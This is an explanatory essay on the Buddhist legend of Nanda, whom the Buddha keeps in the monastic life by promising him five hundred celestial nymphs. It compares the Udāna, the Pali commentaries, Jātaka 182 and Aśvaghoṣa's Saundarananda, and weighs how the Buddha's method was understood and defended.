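# The Buddha, Nanda and the Promise of Celestial Nymphs: Using One Craving to Undo Another

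## Who was Nanda, and what did the Buddha promise him?

Nanda was a half-brother of the Buddha, the Indian teacher who founded Buddhism around the fifth century BCE. He had become a monk but could not stop thinking about the woman he had left at home, and he told his fellow monks that he meant to give up and go back. When the Buddha heard this, he took Nanda by the arm and brought him to a heaven where five hundred nymphs were waiting on the king of the gods. Nanda thought them far lovelier than the woman he missed. The Buddha guaranteed that he would win all five hundred if he kept to the monastic life, so Nanda stayed. When the other monks found out, they mocked him as a hired man. Ashamed, he went off to train alone, and before long he had rid himself of all craving, including his craving for the nymphs. He then released the Buddha from the promise.

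### Nanda and the woman he left

Nanda belonged to the leading family of the Sakyans, whose town was Kapilavatthu. He and the Buddha were both sons of Suddhodana, who had married two sisters, Nanda's mother Mahāpajāpatī and the Buddha's mother Māyā. The two men were therefore both half-brothers and cousins, and the monks in Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Discourse about Nanda*, an online edition of the oldest telling, introduce Nanda both ways. After Māyā died, Mahāpajāpatī nursed the Buddha and brought him up.

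Nanda's age is uncertain. According to Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Ven. Nanda*, a modern retelling from the Pali commentaries, he was born two or three days after the Buddha. Tan (2009), in *(Arahatta) Nanda Sutta*, a study and translation of the same discourse, notes that this would make him about thirty-six at his wedding, which is late for a nobleman, and suggests that he may have been some fifteen years younger.

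The sources agree more about his character. The poet Aśvaghoṣa, who retold the story in Sanskrit, plays on the meaning of "Nanda" (joy) and explains that his looks earned him the epithet "handsome". In Cross's *Canto 2*, an English version of the poem's second canto, Nanda idles his time away on pleasures while his brother, the future Buddha, takes no interest in them. The Pali texts that Tan collects give a similar picture of him as a monk. He once turned up in pressed robes with painted eyes and a glazed bowl, and the Buddha told him off. Another time he wore a robe cut to the Buddha's measurements, and other monks mistook him for the Buddha because he was only a few fingers' breadth shorter. In one discourse the Buddha describes Nanda as strong in lust, but he later named him the best of all the monks at guarding the senses.

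The sources differ on the woman's name and on whether she and Nanda were married. In the oldest telling she has no name. Nanda calls her a Sakyan girl, the *janapadakalyāṇī*, "the most beautiful woman in the country", and remembers that she looked round at him with her hair half-combed as he was leaving and asked him to come back soon. He does not mention a wedding. Tan takes *janapadakalyāṇī* as an epithet, but later commentators treated it as her name. In the Dhammapada commentary, which Burlingame and Khantipālo (1988) present in English, she is "Belle-of-the-Country, Janapada-Kalyāṇī", and the Buddha leads Nanda away during the marriage ceremonies. Other commentators call her Nandā, which Tan suspects may also be an epithet, "the one belonging to Nanda". Nanda also had a sister called Nandā. *The Story about the Elder Nun Nandā*, from Ancient Buddhist Texts, explains that one commentator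 gives the sister all of these names, while another distinguishes three different nuns. Aśvaghoṣa calls the woman Sundarī, "beautiful", and makes her Nanda's wife.

These differences affect how one judges the Buddha. Nanda could have a grievance against him if the Buddha came to his house on his wedding day and left with him, but not if Nanda was a monk pining for a girl he had once said goodbye to.

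### The ideas behind the story

Buddhists hold that a being who dies is reborn in human, animal, divine or some other form, according to how it has acted, and that this cycle does not end on its own. Craving drives the cycle (*taṇhā* in Pali, the language of the oldest complete Buddhist canon, and *tṛṣṇā* in Sanskrit). It is the thirst for pleasure or for existence itself, and the Buddha identified it as the cause of suffering. Nanda's trouble is passion (*rāga*), the sexual form of craving.

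The holy life (*brahmacariya*) is the celibate monastic life of training under the Buddha, and its purpose is to end craving. Someone who ends craving is an awakened disciple (*arahant*) and will not be reborn. The stock formula for this achievement, which appears in Nanda's story, begins "Destroyed is birth".

The gods are subject to all this too. Nanda's nymphs live in the Heaven of the Thirty-three (*Tāvatiṁsa*), whose ruler is Sakka, the Buddhist counterpart of the Hindu god Indra. Life there is long and delightful, but it ends. Tan ranks it among the lowest of the Buddhist heavens, the second above the human world. So by Buddhist standards the Buddha was offering Nanda a rather poor prize. It was also an odd one, because a monk who trains to win nymphs is using the method for ending rebirth to gain another rebirth.

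The story has also become associated with skilful means (*upāya*), teachings or acts that a teacher fits to the condition of the hearer. In some later scriptures, especially the *Lotus Sūtra*, these include misleading people for their own good. TKBF's *Nanda testver tortenete* (2025), an annotated translation from a Hungarian Buddhist college, describes skilful means as a kind of deception that a noble aim excuses, and reports that Buddhists regard Nanda's story as the model case in the Pali canon. Tan thinks it is probably the only Pali discourse in which the Buddha even appears to use such a device, but denies that he told a lie. The word *upāya* does not occur in the oldest telling, but it does occur in a pair of verses elsewhere in the canon, in which Nanda credits his liberation to a Buddha "skilled in means".

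### What a nymph was

An Indian audience would have recognised the nymphs at once as a reward that people earned in a well-known way, though a modern reader may take them for Nanda's private fantasy. *Apsarases* (Covill 2005), a study of how Buddhist writers dealt with these figures, is the best guide here.

The nymph (*accharā* in Pali, *apsaras* in Sanskrit) is a minor female divinity who sings and dances and is irresistibly beautiful. In the *Rāmāyaṇa*, one of the two great Sanskrit epics, the nymphs rise from the ocean when it is churned in the earliest times. Neither the gods nor their rivals will marry them, so they become available to all. Later authors place them in Indra's heaven, where they entertain men who earned their place there through good conduct, careful ritual or courage in battle. This entertainment was openly sexual. According to the *Atharva Veda*, an early collection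 of hymns and spells, a virtuous man will have many women in heaven and a whole body, including his sexual organ. In the *Mahābhārata*, the other great epic, the nymphs have narrow waists, give flirtatious glances and wear very little.

The nymphs' dealings with ascetics matter most for Nanda. Holy men who practise austerities build up a power that alarms Indra, so he sends nymphs to seduce them and break it. Ascetics who resist receive the same nymphs in heaven as their reward. Covill contrasts these sages, who are chaste first and rewarded later, with Saint Augustine, who prayed for chastity but not yet. Aśvaghoṣa relies on this convention. In Cross's *Canto 10*, which is set in heaven, he describes the nymphs as the gods' reward for ascetic practices, and the Buddha tells Nanda to "practise now the utmost asceticism to pay their price". The bargain was a conventional one, so Nanda was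 not being especially gullible when he agreed to it.

Buddhist families also knew the idea that a man might stay celibate to win celestial nymphs. Covill retells the story of a monk named Sudinna, whose relatives want him back. They show him heaps of gold, and when that fails, they send in his former wife in all her finery. She asks him what the nymphs are like for whose sake he is living the holy life. He answers that he is not doing it for nymphs and calls her "sister", and she faints. She must have assumed that a celibate man was saving himself for somebody.

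All this was uncomfortable for a religion of restraint, and Buddhist authors mostly solved the problem by keeping the nymphs and leaving out the sex. The *Vimāna-vatthu*, a Pali collection, describes lay people, most of them women, who have reached heaven through generosity. A resident may have up to a hundred thousand nymphs, who wait on her, sing and dance but never appear as possible lovers. Covill suggests that early Buddhists needed a heaven that would appeal to laywomen, who may have been their most regular alms-givers, and that one full of courtesans would not have done so. Elsewhere, Sakka sends a nymph to seduce a hermit, and when someone later grants her a wish, she asks never to have to do it again. A monk who dies of exertion while meditating wakes up in heaven and calls the approaching nymphs demons, because he had been aiming for liberation and has failed to reach it. The *Mahāvastu*,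 a Sanskrit life of the Buddha, promises thousands of nymphs to anyone who cleans a Buddhist shrine, but adds that he will feel no lust for any of them.

Commentators could treat older material the same way. An early Pali text mentions in passing that the monk Mahākassapa turned away five hundred deities, but doesn't explain what they wanted. Covill thinks they were probably nymphs making advances, which is a guess, though a reasonable one given nymphs' reputation. Dhammapāla, a commentator who wrote many centuries later, also takes them for nymphs, but says they offered the monk food, which he declined so that poorer donors could have the merit of feeding him.

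According to Covill, Nanda's story is the only early Buddhist legend that keeps the nymphs' sexuality in the foreground. The plot depends on Nanda wanting them, so nobody could turn them into chaste attendants without losing the bargain that the other monks laugh at. The commentators could soften only minor details. The nymphs are "dove-footed", meaning that their feet are pink, and Tan reports the explanation that the colour comes from gifts of massage oil in earlier lives. To justify the Buddha's own part in the bargain, the commentators compared him to a doctor.

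### The two main sources

The oldest telling of Nanda's story is in the Udāna, or "inspired utterances", a book of the Pali canon. According to Kovačević (2019), *Udāna or Buddha's Inspired Utterances*, the book has eight chapters of ten discourses, each combining a prose account of an occasion with the utterance it prompted, usually a short verse and nearly always the Buddha's. Nanda's story is the second discourse of the third chapter and is only a few pages long.

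Nobody can give a firm year for the Udāna's version of Nanda's story. Covill counts the Udāna among the oldest Pali texts, and Tzohar (2019), in *Reading Aśvaghoṣa Across Boundaries*, calls its version possibly the earliest. Monks passed the canon on by heart for generations before they wrote it down, which Sri Lankan tradition places in the first century BCE. The collection also seems to have grown in stages, which Anālayo (2015), in *Saṁyukta-āgama Studies*, traces partly by comparing its prose with a Chinese parallel. The verse that closes Nanda's story doesn't help date it. The verse praises a monk who has got out of the mire and crushed the thorn of sense desire, but it mentions neither Nanda nor nymphs. It would suit any awakened disciple, so the verse could be old and the story attached to it later.

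The Pali commentaries are later still. Tan dates Dhammapāla, who commented on the Udāna, to about the fifth century CE. Much of what people now remember of the story, such as the interrupted wedding, comes from commentators, not the Udāna.

The other main source is Aśvaghoṣa's *Saundarananda*, or "Handsome Nanda", a Sanskrit poem in eighteen cantos. Keerthi, in the *Saundarananda* entry of a database of Sanskrit works, counts more than 1,060 verses and dates the poem to about 150 CE. Tzohar places it in either the first or second century. The poem is a *mahākāvya*, a long and highly ornamented narrative poem of the kind Sanskrit poets wrote for courtly audiences. Aśvaghoṣa's two *mahākāvyas*, this one and a life of the Buddha, are the earliest that survive. Aśvaghoṣa came from Sāketa, the modern Ayodhyā, and the closing notes to his works describe him as a monk, preacher and poet.

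Covill, who translated Aśvaghoṣa's poem as *Handsome Nanda*, considers it an "unashamed piece of proselytism" for cultivated readers. How well it persuaded them is unknown. Chinese and Tibetan Buddhists translated Aśvaghoṣa's life of the Buddha but not this poem, and it attracted no commentaries.

Neither source is a historical account. TKBF calls the story obviously fictional, and most readers who do not already believe in flights to heaven will agree. The dispute over the Buddha's conduct does not depend on whether the story happened, because Buddhists preserved it as an example of how their teacher acted and felt obliged to defend him.

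### The promise and the puzzle

In the Udāna, the Buddha tells Nanda to take delight and declares himself Nanda's guarantor (*pāṭibhoga*; Aśvaghoṣa uses the Sanskrit *pratibhū*) for winning the five hundred nymphs. A guarantor stands surety for a promise or a debt and need not supply the goods himself. Aśvaghoṣa brings this out by having the Buddha explain that the pleasures of heaven are the fruit of a person's own good action and that no one else confers them. On the Buddhist view, living well as a monk already led to a pleasant rebirth, so the Buddha was vouching that this would hold for Nanda if he stayed.

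The trouble with the offer is that it was meant to work in the opposite way from the usual Buddhist remedy for passion. As Cross notes in his commentary on the heaven canto, the discourses usually prescribe attention to what is unattractive, and in the poem another monk has already lectured Nanda on the repulsiveness of the body. The Buddha instead took Nanda to heaven, showed him the most attractive beings in the universe, and asked him to compare them with the woman he longed for. By the time Nanda returned, he longed for five hundred nymphs instead.

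The Buddha deliberately increased Nanda's craving. The Udāna gives no motive, but Aśvaghoṣa writes that the Buddha wanted to kill the passion in Nanda and so brought about an even greater one. Covill asks, "Why would he actually try to aggravate lust in someone?" According to the Buddha's own teaching, craving made Nanda suffer.

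## How do the Pali texts tell the story?

The narrator of the Udāna reports what people did and said in plain, repetitive prose and gives almost no reasons. Nobody in the text asks why the Buddha made Nanda's lust worse. Later Pali commentators retold the story with additions, most of which address something in the Udāna version that a devout reader might find puzzling or embarrassing.

### The discourse in the Udāna

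The Buddha is staying at Jeta's Wood, a monastery outside the city of Sāvatthī. Nanda tells a number of monks that he takes no delight in the holy life, cannot endure it and is going to give up the training. *Nandasuttaṁ*, a line-by-line edition of the Pali from Ancient Buddhist Texts, translates his phrase for the life he wants to go back to as "what is inferior". This was the monks' usual phrase for lay life, and Nanda uses it even while he longs to go home.

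One monk reports this to the Buddha, who sends for Nanda and asks whether it is true. When Nanda says it is, the Buddha asks what is wrong, without scolding him or arguing. Nanda tells him about the Sakyan girl with the half-combed hair. The editor at Ancient Buddhist Texts thinks this answer may go back to a real remark, because the Pali for "half-combed hair" has an unusual grammatical ending. That is thin evidence, since a storyteller could have used the same ending.

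The Buddha does not reply. He takes Nanda by the arm, and they vanish from the monastery as quickly as a strong man might bend or stretch his arm. They appear in the Heaven of the Thirty-three, where five hundred nymphs have come to wait on Sakka. The Buddha asks Nanda whether he sees them, and then who is lovelier, the Sakyan girl or the nymphs.

Nanda answers that beside the nymphs she is like a maimed she-monkey with its ears and nose cut off. She does not count, he says, and is not even a fraction of them. Tan notes that the phrase about fractions is a stock one, found in other discourses too. The monkey seems to be this storyteller's own addition, and translators disagree about what has happened to it. Thanissaro's *Nanda (Nanda Sutta)* has "cauterized", Ireland's *Nanda Sutta* has "mutilated", and Tan has "singed". Tan says the Pali word, *paluṭṭha*, is in no current dictionary. The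 Udāna's commentator took it to mean that the animal's limbs were burning, a detail that the later versions expand on.

Ireland, in *Notes on the Udana*, cites Nanda's answer as an example of the Udana's humour. Nanda is the target of the joke. He was ready to leave the order for this woman, but after one look at prettier ones he finds her hideous, even though the Buddha has said nothing against her.

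Nanda had complained that he was *anabhirato*, "without delight", in the holy life. The Buddha now tells him *abhirama*, "take delight", and offers himself as guarantor for the nymphs. Nanda replies, using the same verb, that if the Buddha is his guarantor he will take delight in the holy life. Nanda adds the condition himself, since the Buddha states none. The Buddha offers to cure Nanda's lack of enjoyment and doesn't ask him to practise for a better reason. The narrator doesn't ask whether the Buddha could honestly guarantee such a thing.

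They return to the monastery the way they came, and the monks hear about the arrangement. Nanda's companions start calling him a *bhataka*, or hireling, and an *upakkitaka*. Tan finds two explanations of the second word in the commentaries. It may mean someone who has been bought, like a slave, or it may mean a buyer. The first reading makes the Buddha the one who bought Nanda, so the taunt reflects on him too, while the second blames only Nanda, for turning the holy life into a purchase. Tan thinks "buyer" fits better and that "bought" would be very strong language, but still prints "one who is bought" in the translation.

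It is also unclear how cruel the mockery was. Tan pictures young monks teasing a friend. Thanissaro, in a note to *Nanda (Nanda Sutta)*, hears sarcasm in their calling him "Venerable Nanda", because monks did not normally address each other so formally while the Buddha was alive. The title is weak evidence by itself, though, since the monk who first told the Buddha about Nanda's unhappiness also called Nanda "Venerable", without mockery.

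Nanda is distressed, ashamed and disgusted by what his friends are calling him. Tan interprets this as Nanda realising that his lust does not belong in a monk's life. That is plausible, but the Udāna mentions only the name-calling as the cause. Nanda goes off to live alone, practises with great energy and before long becomes an awakened disciple. The narrator describes this in stock formulas and never mentions what Nanda meditated on or when he stopped wanting the nymphs.

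That night a deity lights up all of Jeta's Wood and tells the Buddha what Nanda has achieved, which the Buddha also comes to know for himself. In the morning Nanda goes to release the Buddha from his promise. The Buddha replies that he already knew of Nanda's achievement, and that he was released from the promise the moment Nanda's mind was freed.

The Buddha then speaks the closing verse about the mire and the thorn, which ends with the monk no longer trembling at pleasure or pain. The Thai edition has "mire of sensuality", which would tie the verse a little more closely to Nanda's trouble. Thanissaro translates that reading but notes that the Burmese, Sri Lankan and standard Western editions have only "mire", and that a parallel verse in the *Udānavarga*, a Buddhist verse collection, essentially agrees with them.

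### What the Udāna leaves out

Nanda is already a monk when the discourse begins, and he mentions leaving home only as the moment when the girl spoke to him. The Udāna does not indicate whether he wanted to go. The commentators add that the Buddha got him out of the house by handing him a bowl, and then ordained him against his wishes.

The texts also don't defend the method, and nothing in them suggests that anyone thought it needed defending. Nobody tells Nanda that heaven's pleasures end or that a monk should want something better, as a Buddhist teacher normally would. As far as the narrator shows, he gives up the nymphs because his friends laughed at him for wanting them, not because anyone convinced him that they weren't worth having.

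The narrator doesn't say who told the other monks about the promise, only that "the monks heard". Since Nanda and the Buddha were the only two people on the journey, one of them presumably told the others, but nothing indicates which, or that the Buddha wanted the monks to jeer at Nanda. It is also uncertain whether Nanda physically went anywhere. According to Tan, the Udāna's commentator mentions both a real visit to heaven and a vision that the Buddha induced.

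These gaps allow two readings. In the first, the Buddha foresaw every step, including the jeering and the shame. Tan takes this view, writing that the Buddha "clearly comprehends what he is doing and what would happen". In the second, the Buddha used a prize to keep a wavering monk in the order, and the mockery that then changed Nanda was unplanned. The Udāna alone is consistent with both. The Buddha shows no surprise when Nanda comes to release him from his promise, but by then he has read Nanda's mind and heard the news from a deity, so this does not show that he had expected it from the start.

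### Nanda's own verses

In the Theragāthā, a canonical collection of verses ascribed to the early monks, Nanda tells his own story in two verses, numbers 157 and 158. In the translation *Nanda*, he recalls that "inappropriate attention" had made him devoted to ornament, restless, vain and driven by sensual passion. Then, with the help of a Buddha "skilled in strategies", and by practising appropriately, he plucked his mind out of "becoming", the continued existence that craving produces. Rhys Davids's older translation, also titled *Nanda*, renders the Buddha's skill more warmly as his "skilful art benign".

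The verses show that at least one early poet connected Nanda with a Buddha who used clever methods. They mention no woman, heaven or promise, so they do not show that the method was the nymphs. The first fault they mention is a love of finery, which suits the monk with the painted eyes and pressed robes at least as well as the lovesick one. Nanda also takes some of the credit, since he is the one who practises and does the plucking.

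The commentator on the Theragāthā adds a setting for Nanda's verses. In Rhys Davids's translation, Nanda is enjoying his freedom after his awakening when he exclaims, "O excellent method of the Master", and rejoices that it drew him out of the bog of rebirth. He sounds more grateful here than in the verses. But the account leading up to his exclamation goes straight from his unwanted ordination to the Master training away his distaste, without mentioning the nymphs. Readers who take "skilled in strategies" as Nanda's comment on the trip to heaven are combining two texts. That is a natural reading, and the verses don't rule it out.

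### The burnt monkey and the bait

The Dhammapada is the best-known verse anthology in the Pali canon, and its commentator attached stories to its verses. Nanda's story goes with verses 13 and 14, which compare lust entering an untrained mind to rain breaking through a badly thatched roof. Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Nanda the Elder* gives Burlingame's full translation. According to the translation's notes, the nymph episode is almost word for word the same as in the Udāna. This makes the commentary's additions easy to spot.

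In the new version, the Buddha points out a greedy she-monkey on the way to heaven. She is sitting on a charred stump in a burnt field, and the fire has taken her ears, nose and tail. When the Buddha later asks Nanda to compare his wife with the nymphs, Nanda answers that she is as far below them as the monkey is below her. This explains why a man in love would think of a mutilated monkey, since he had just seen one. It is also kinder to his wife, who now ranks halfway between the monkey and the nymphs instead of being as ugly as the monkey. But it makes the Buddha partly responsible for the insult, because he showed Nanda the monkey beforehand. In the Udāna he only asked the question, and Nanda came up with the comparison himself.

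The Udāna's commentator describes Nanda's beloved at length. In Tan's summary, she is neither too tall nor too short, too fat nor too thin, too dark nor too pale. Her skin lights up the space around her for ten or twelve forearms' length, and at a hundred and twenty she would still look sixteen. Her beauty makes it understandable that Nanda misses her, and means that only superhuman nymphs could surpass her.

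Two translations of the commentary disagree about who feels ashamed when the monks mock Nanda. In Burlingame's, the monks "despised him, were ashamed of him, and tormented him", and he "nevertheless" went off to practise, so the mockery is an obstacle he overcomes. In *Nanda-tthera-vatthu*, the Hungarian college's translation (Körtvélyesi, Asszonyi and colleagues, 2025), Nanda himself feels upset, ashamed and disgusted, as he does in the Udāna's Pali. The Hungarian version is probably right, because the commentator was copying the Udāna closely here, and there was probably no rival tradition in which the mockery didn't hurt him.

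The commentator also continues the story past the end of the Udāna. Some monks ask Nanda whether he is still dissatisfied, and when he answers that he has no inclination towards a layman's life, they accuse him of lying. The Buddha defends him, explaining that Nanda used to be like a badly thatched house and is now like a well-thatched one. With this comparison the commentator links the story to the two verses and has the Buddha vouch for Nanda's awakening. The Buddha also remarks that Nanda has been striving for a monk's goal "from the day he saw the celestial nymphs", whereas in the Udāna Nanda begins to practise in earnest only after his friends have shamed him. The commentary therefore places the turning point earlier, in heaven, and credits it to the Buddha's intervention.

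The monks then marvel among themselves that the Buddha won Nanda to obedience by using the nymphs "as a lure". Körtvélyesi and colleagues use the Hungarian word for bait, *csali*. The word is frank, but the monks mean it as praise for their teacher. The Buddha comes in, hears what they are discussing and, without correcting them, says that he did the same to Nanda in a previous life.

In that life, Nanda was a donkey. His owner, a merchant named Kappaṭa, takes him from Benares to Takkasilā with a load of pottery, covering seven leagues a day, and lets him wander while the pottery is being sold. The donkey meets a female, who asks whether anyone rubs his feet and back after such a long journey. The commentator explains that nobody rubs a donkey's feet and that she only wanted to make him fond of her. The donkey decides that he has a hard life and refuses to go home. The merchant tries gentle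 words, then threatens to cut him to pieces with a goad that has a sixteen-inch thorn, and the donkey threatens to kick the merchant's teeth out. Then the merchant notices the female and promises to find the donkey a beautiful mate with a face like mother-of-pearl. The donkey is so pleased that he offers to travel fourteen leagues a day.

A few days later the donkey asks for his mate. The merchant says he will keep his word but will provide food for only one donkey. He leaves the donkey to consider whether that will also feed a mate and, later, foals. Hearing this, the donkey loses his desire. The Buddha identifies the donkey as Nanda, the mate as Janapada-Kalyāṇī and the merchant as himself.

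The tale is obviously meant to be funny, but it also helps the Buddha's defenders. It gives his conduct a precedent and, since persuasion and threats have both failed, suggests that some creatures respond only to bait. It also shows the prize losing its appeal, which the Udāna does not. The donkey no longer wants a mate once he hears about the burdens of family life.

The tale is a strange choice as an excuse, however. The merchant wants his pottery carried, and the bait gets him an offer of twice the work. He mentions the problem of food only after the donkey has walked home. The donkey gains nothing except the end of a desire that the merchant had encouraged. If the Buddha's treatment of Nanda was acceptable because he acted for Nanda's good, a merchant looking after his own business is a poor model for it. The commentator seems not to have minded, or perhaps the tale was already in circulation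 and was too good to leave out. The tale does not appear in the present Jātaka collection, the main Pali collection of the Buddha's past lives, according to Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Story about the Elder Nanda*, a revision of Burlingame's translation.

### Jātaka 182

The Jātaka collection has a story about Nanda, but with a different animal and moral. A typical Jātaka opens with an incident from the Buddha's time, then tells a similar story from a past life and ends by identifying who was who. Number 182 opens with Nanda's temptation.

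In Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Saṅgāmāvacarajātaka*, Nanda is so lovesick that he turns yellow and his veins stand out. The Buddha thinks, "What if I could establish Nanda as an Arahat!" The Udāna has nothing like this. The thought comes before the journey starts, so readers already know that the Buddha wants more than to keep his brother in the order.

The journey has become a tour, in which the Buddha asks whether Nanda has ever seen the Himalayas, takes him by the hand and flies him over them. They pass the burnt monkey, which the Buddha tells Nanda to take a good look at, and then great lakes, rivers and mountains of gold, silver and gems. In heaven Sakka arrives with twenty-five million handmaids as well as the five hundred nymphs. Translators differ on how far the Buddha is responsible for Nanda's response. In the Ancient Buddhist Texts version he "made Nanda look" at the nymphs again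 and again with desire, but Warren, in *Virtue Is Its Own Reward*, writes that he "suffered" Nanda to do so, meaning only that he let him.

The bargain has changed as well. Nanda asks how one wins such nymphs, and the Buddha answers that one does it by living as a monk. Nanda then asks the Buddha to guarantee this, and in Warren's translation he obtains the guarantee "in the presence of the assembled gods". The terms are now explicit and witnessed, and the request comes from Nanda. This makes the Buddha look less like a salesman, because he answers a question truthfully, by Buddhist standards, and then agrees to vouch for the answer.

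On their return the Buddha himself spreads the news. He tells Sāriputta, one of his chief disciples, then Moggallāna, Kassapa, Anuruddha, Ānanda and the rest of the eighty great disciples, and finally most of the other monks. Sāriputta goes to Nanda and asks whether the report is true and, if he is living in chastity for the sake of women, how he differs from a hired labourer. The others shame him in the same way, one after another. Nanda thinks he has behaved badly, summons his courage and becomes an awakened disciple.

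The storyteller has replaced the jeering of a few companions with a rebuke from the most respected men in the order. This is harder to object to than bullying, and Sāriputta gives Nanda an argument, whereas the companions in the Udāna only called him names. Nanda's reaction is also better, since he is ashamed of what he did and not merely of what people are calling him.

In this version's story of a past life, Nanda was a king's war elephant and the Buddha was the elephant's trainer. When the king attacked Benares, the defenders threw hot mud and stones from the walls, and the elephant turned back in terror. The trainer told him that he was a hero who was accustomed to battle, and that retreat was unworthy of him. The elephant went back, pulled up the pillars in front of the gate like mushrooms, broke in and captured the city.

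The trainer persuades the elephant with a single speech that appeals to his pride and offers no reward. The monks in the same Jātaka similarly praise Nanda for needing only one admonition to feel ashamed and reform, and they don't mention a lure. The two commentaries therefore disagree about what changed Nanda, since the monks in the Dhammapada commentary credit the nymphs and those in the Jātaka credit the rebuke. The Udāna includes both events in sequence and does not rank them, although the shame comes immediately before the practice that freed him.

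*Ven. Nanda's Story*, a later retelling from Ancient Buddhist Texts that draws on the commentaries, combines the two explanations into a single plan. After returning from heaven, the Buddha assembles the monks, tells them what has happened and orders them to taunt Nanda as a servant who wants payment. The retelling defends each stage separately, comparing the nymphs to a doctor's medicine and the whole procedure to loosening an old nail by hitting it with another. Because the Buddha now orders the mockery himself, his success can't be put down to luck, but he is also responsible for humiliating his brother. Nanda's remorse has a new reason too, since he decides that he committed "a grave misdeed" by holding the Buddha to the guarantee, even though the Buddha had offered it without being asked, as in the Udāna.

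## What does Aśvaghoṣa's poem change?

In the Udāna, Nanda releases the Buddha from the promise of nymphs only after awakening. In Aśvaghoṣa's *Saundarananda*, he gives up the nymphs much earlier, when a friend explains that heaven does not last. He then asks the Buddha to teach him something better, so he understands the purpose of the training that frees him while he is doing it. Aśvaghoṣa also has another monk try ordinary persuasion on Nanda first, and the Buddha turns to the nymphs only when that fails.

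### Misery and two failed sermons

At the start of canto 7, Nanda has just been made a monk against his will. In Cross's *Canto 7* he wears the robe "with his body but not with his mind". It is spring, and whatever he sees in the forest reminds him of Sundarī. When he sees a flowering creeper wound round a mango tree, he wonders when she will hold him like that. He keeps remembering that she told him to be back before the paint on her face was dry, a detail that replaces the half-combed hair of the Udāna.

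In the Udāna, Nanda announces that he is leaving, but in the poem he argues for it. For more than twenty verses he lists gods, kings and sages who gave in to desire. The sun god turned into a stallion to mate with the dawn goddess, and King Pāṇḍu slept with his wife although a curse meant he would die of it. Several of these men fell for nymphs, as Nanda is about to. The sage Viśvāmitra spent ten years with one and thought it had been a day. Nanda reasons that if they could not resist, a weaker man has no chance.

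His second, more respectable argument is that a man who wears the robe while his mind is elsewhere is neither a householder nor a monk. He is there and not there, like a lamp in a picture, and he gets nothing out of this world or the next. Nanda used to think a man of good family could not decently take the robe off, but he recalls several kings who left their hermitages and put their crowns back on. He decides to go home the next time the Buddha leaves to beg for alms.

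Before Nanda can go, another monk notices his tears and kindly asks what is wrong. In *Canto 8* Nanda takes the monk's hand, goes with him to a quiet corner of the forest and admits that he cannot enjoy religious practice without the woman he loves. The monk shakes his head, privately compares Nanda to a dog that wants to eat its own vomit, and delivers a sermon against women. He says that they have honey in their speech and poison in their hearts, that a man can catch the wind or an angry snake but not a woman's mind, and that even women who climb onto their husbands' funeral pyres are incapable of real friendship. He then asks whether Sundarī would still look beautiful if she were dirty and naked, with her nails, teeth and hair in their natural state.

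Nanda is thinking about her so hard that he does not hear a word. The monk tries again in Canto 9, attacking Nanda's pride in his strength, looks and youth. He tells him that a body is more fragile than an unbaked clay pot, that the strongest heroes of legend were all brought down, and that youth, like the water in a river, does not come back. This fails too, and the monk reports to the Buddha that Nanda is thinking of home.

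Cross, who interprets the poem through Zen Buddhism, thinks Aśvaghoṣa created this monk to satirise men who despise women. The plot partly supports this, since the sermons achieve nothing. But the narrator calls the monk's advice salutary and compares Nanda to a sick man who wants to die and so ignores a well-meaning doctor. Cross has to read such praise as ironic. It seems more likely that the monk gave fairly standard advice too early. When Nanda finally meditates in canto 17, he examines the body and finds it impure and impermanent, which is much of what the monk had told him.

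The failed sermons make the Buddha easier to defend because someone has already tried words without success, as in the Pali commentator's tale of the merchant and the donkey.

### The monkey, the garden and the guarantee

In canto 10 the Buddha takes Nanda by the hand and flies him to the Himalayas, which Aśvaghoṣa fills with peacocks, tigers and a yak with its tail caught in a tree. A red-faced, one-eyed female monkey follows behind a passing troop. The Buddha asks which is lovelier, this monkey or the woman Nanda longs for. Nanda smirks and asks how anyone could measure the gap between a monkey and "that most excellent of women your sister-in-law".

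Aśvaghoṣa has the Buddha make the rude comparison, which Nanda makes himself in the Pali versions. In the poem, the Buddha asks the question outright, and Nanda still defends his wife.

They go on to Indra's garden, where the trees bear robes, jewellery and musical instruments as fruit, and some trees display all six Indian seasons at once. The residents do not age, tire or grieve, and after one look at them Nanda thinks of the human world as a cremation ground. Then the nymphs come out from among the trees, like lightning from rainclouds, and he trembles with passion. In Cross's translation, he can bear the sight only because the Buddha's power protects him. Aśvaghoṣa uses a series of similes to explain why the Buddha is making the passion worse, and the Buddha then asks for a second comparison. Nanda answers that his wife is as far below the nymphs as the monkey was below her.

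In the Udāna the bargain follows at once and Nanda seems content with it, but in the poem he is in agony. He joins his hands like a beggar and says a mild passion used to warm him, but now a blaze is burning him up. He asks the Buddha to pour the water of his voice on it, and says he will die otherwise. In Covill's translation, he says the snake of lust has bitten him in the heart, and cries, "Great physician, prescribe a remedy!"

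In Aśvaghoṣa's poem, Nanda asks the Buddha to stop his pain, not to give him the nymphs. The Buddha can therefore claim that Nanda asked for treatment, something he never does in the Udāna. The claim is rather weak because the Buddha had just caused most of the pain.

The Buddha tells Nanda that he can win the nymphs only by practising dharma, the Buddha's teaching and the way of life that goes with it, and not by force, service, gifts or good looks. Success is then certain, he says, whereas a man on earth may show off his archery and still not win a woman. In verse 63 the Buddha guarantees that Nanda will be united with the nymphs provided he keeps to his observance, a condition he did not state in the Udāna. He also calls them ageless and does not mention that a stay in heaven ends.

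Cross calls the vision "a convenient fiction" and finds hidden meanings in it. For instance, Cross suggests that the verb for Nanda's union with the nymphs might mean only that he will live in harmony with them. That would make the promise more innocent, but Nanda obviously takes it as sexual, and nothing later in the story depends on the other sense. Aśvaghoṣa also treats heaven as real. In the next canto a monk warns Nanda at length that people fall out of it, which would be pointless if nobody could get there.

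### What Ānanda tells Nanda

Back on earth, Nanda looks like a model monk. In Canto 11 he restrains his unruly mind and does not react when people mention his wife. But he has "installed the apsarases already in his heart". Restraint and desire, like water and fire together, smother him and burn him dry, and the handsome Nanda turns ugly. The bargain has ended his longing for Sundarī and made him keep the rules, but he is at least as passionate as before and no happier.

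Ānanda, the Buddha's cousin and attendant, comes to see Nanda. He congratulates him on his self-control, then asks permission to raise one doubt. He warns that advice that is both agreeable and good is as rare as medicine that is both sweet and wholesome. Then he asks whether it is true, as people are saying, that Nanda is practising dharma to earn nymphs as wages. Aśvaghoṣa's word for a man who works for wages, *bhṛtaka*, is the Sanskrit form of *bhataka*, or hireling, which the monks call Nanda in the Udāna. Aśvaghoṣa replaces the jeering monks with a rumour that a friend repeats to Nanda in private, giving him the chance to deny it.

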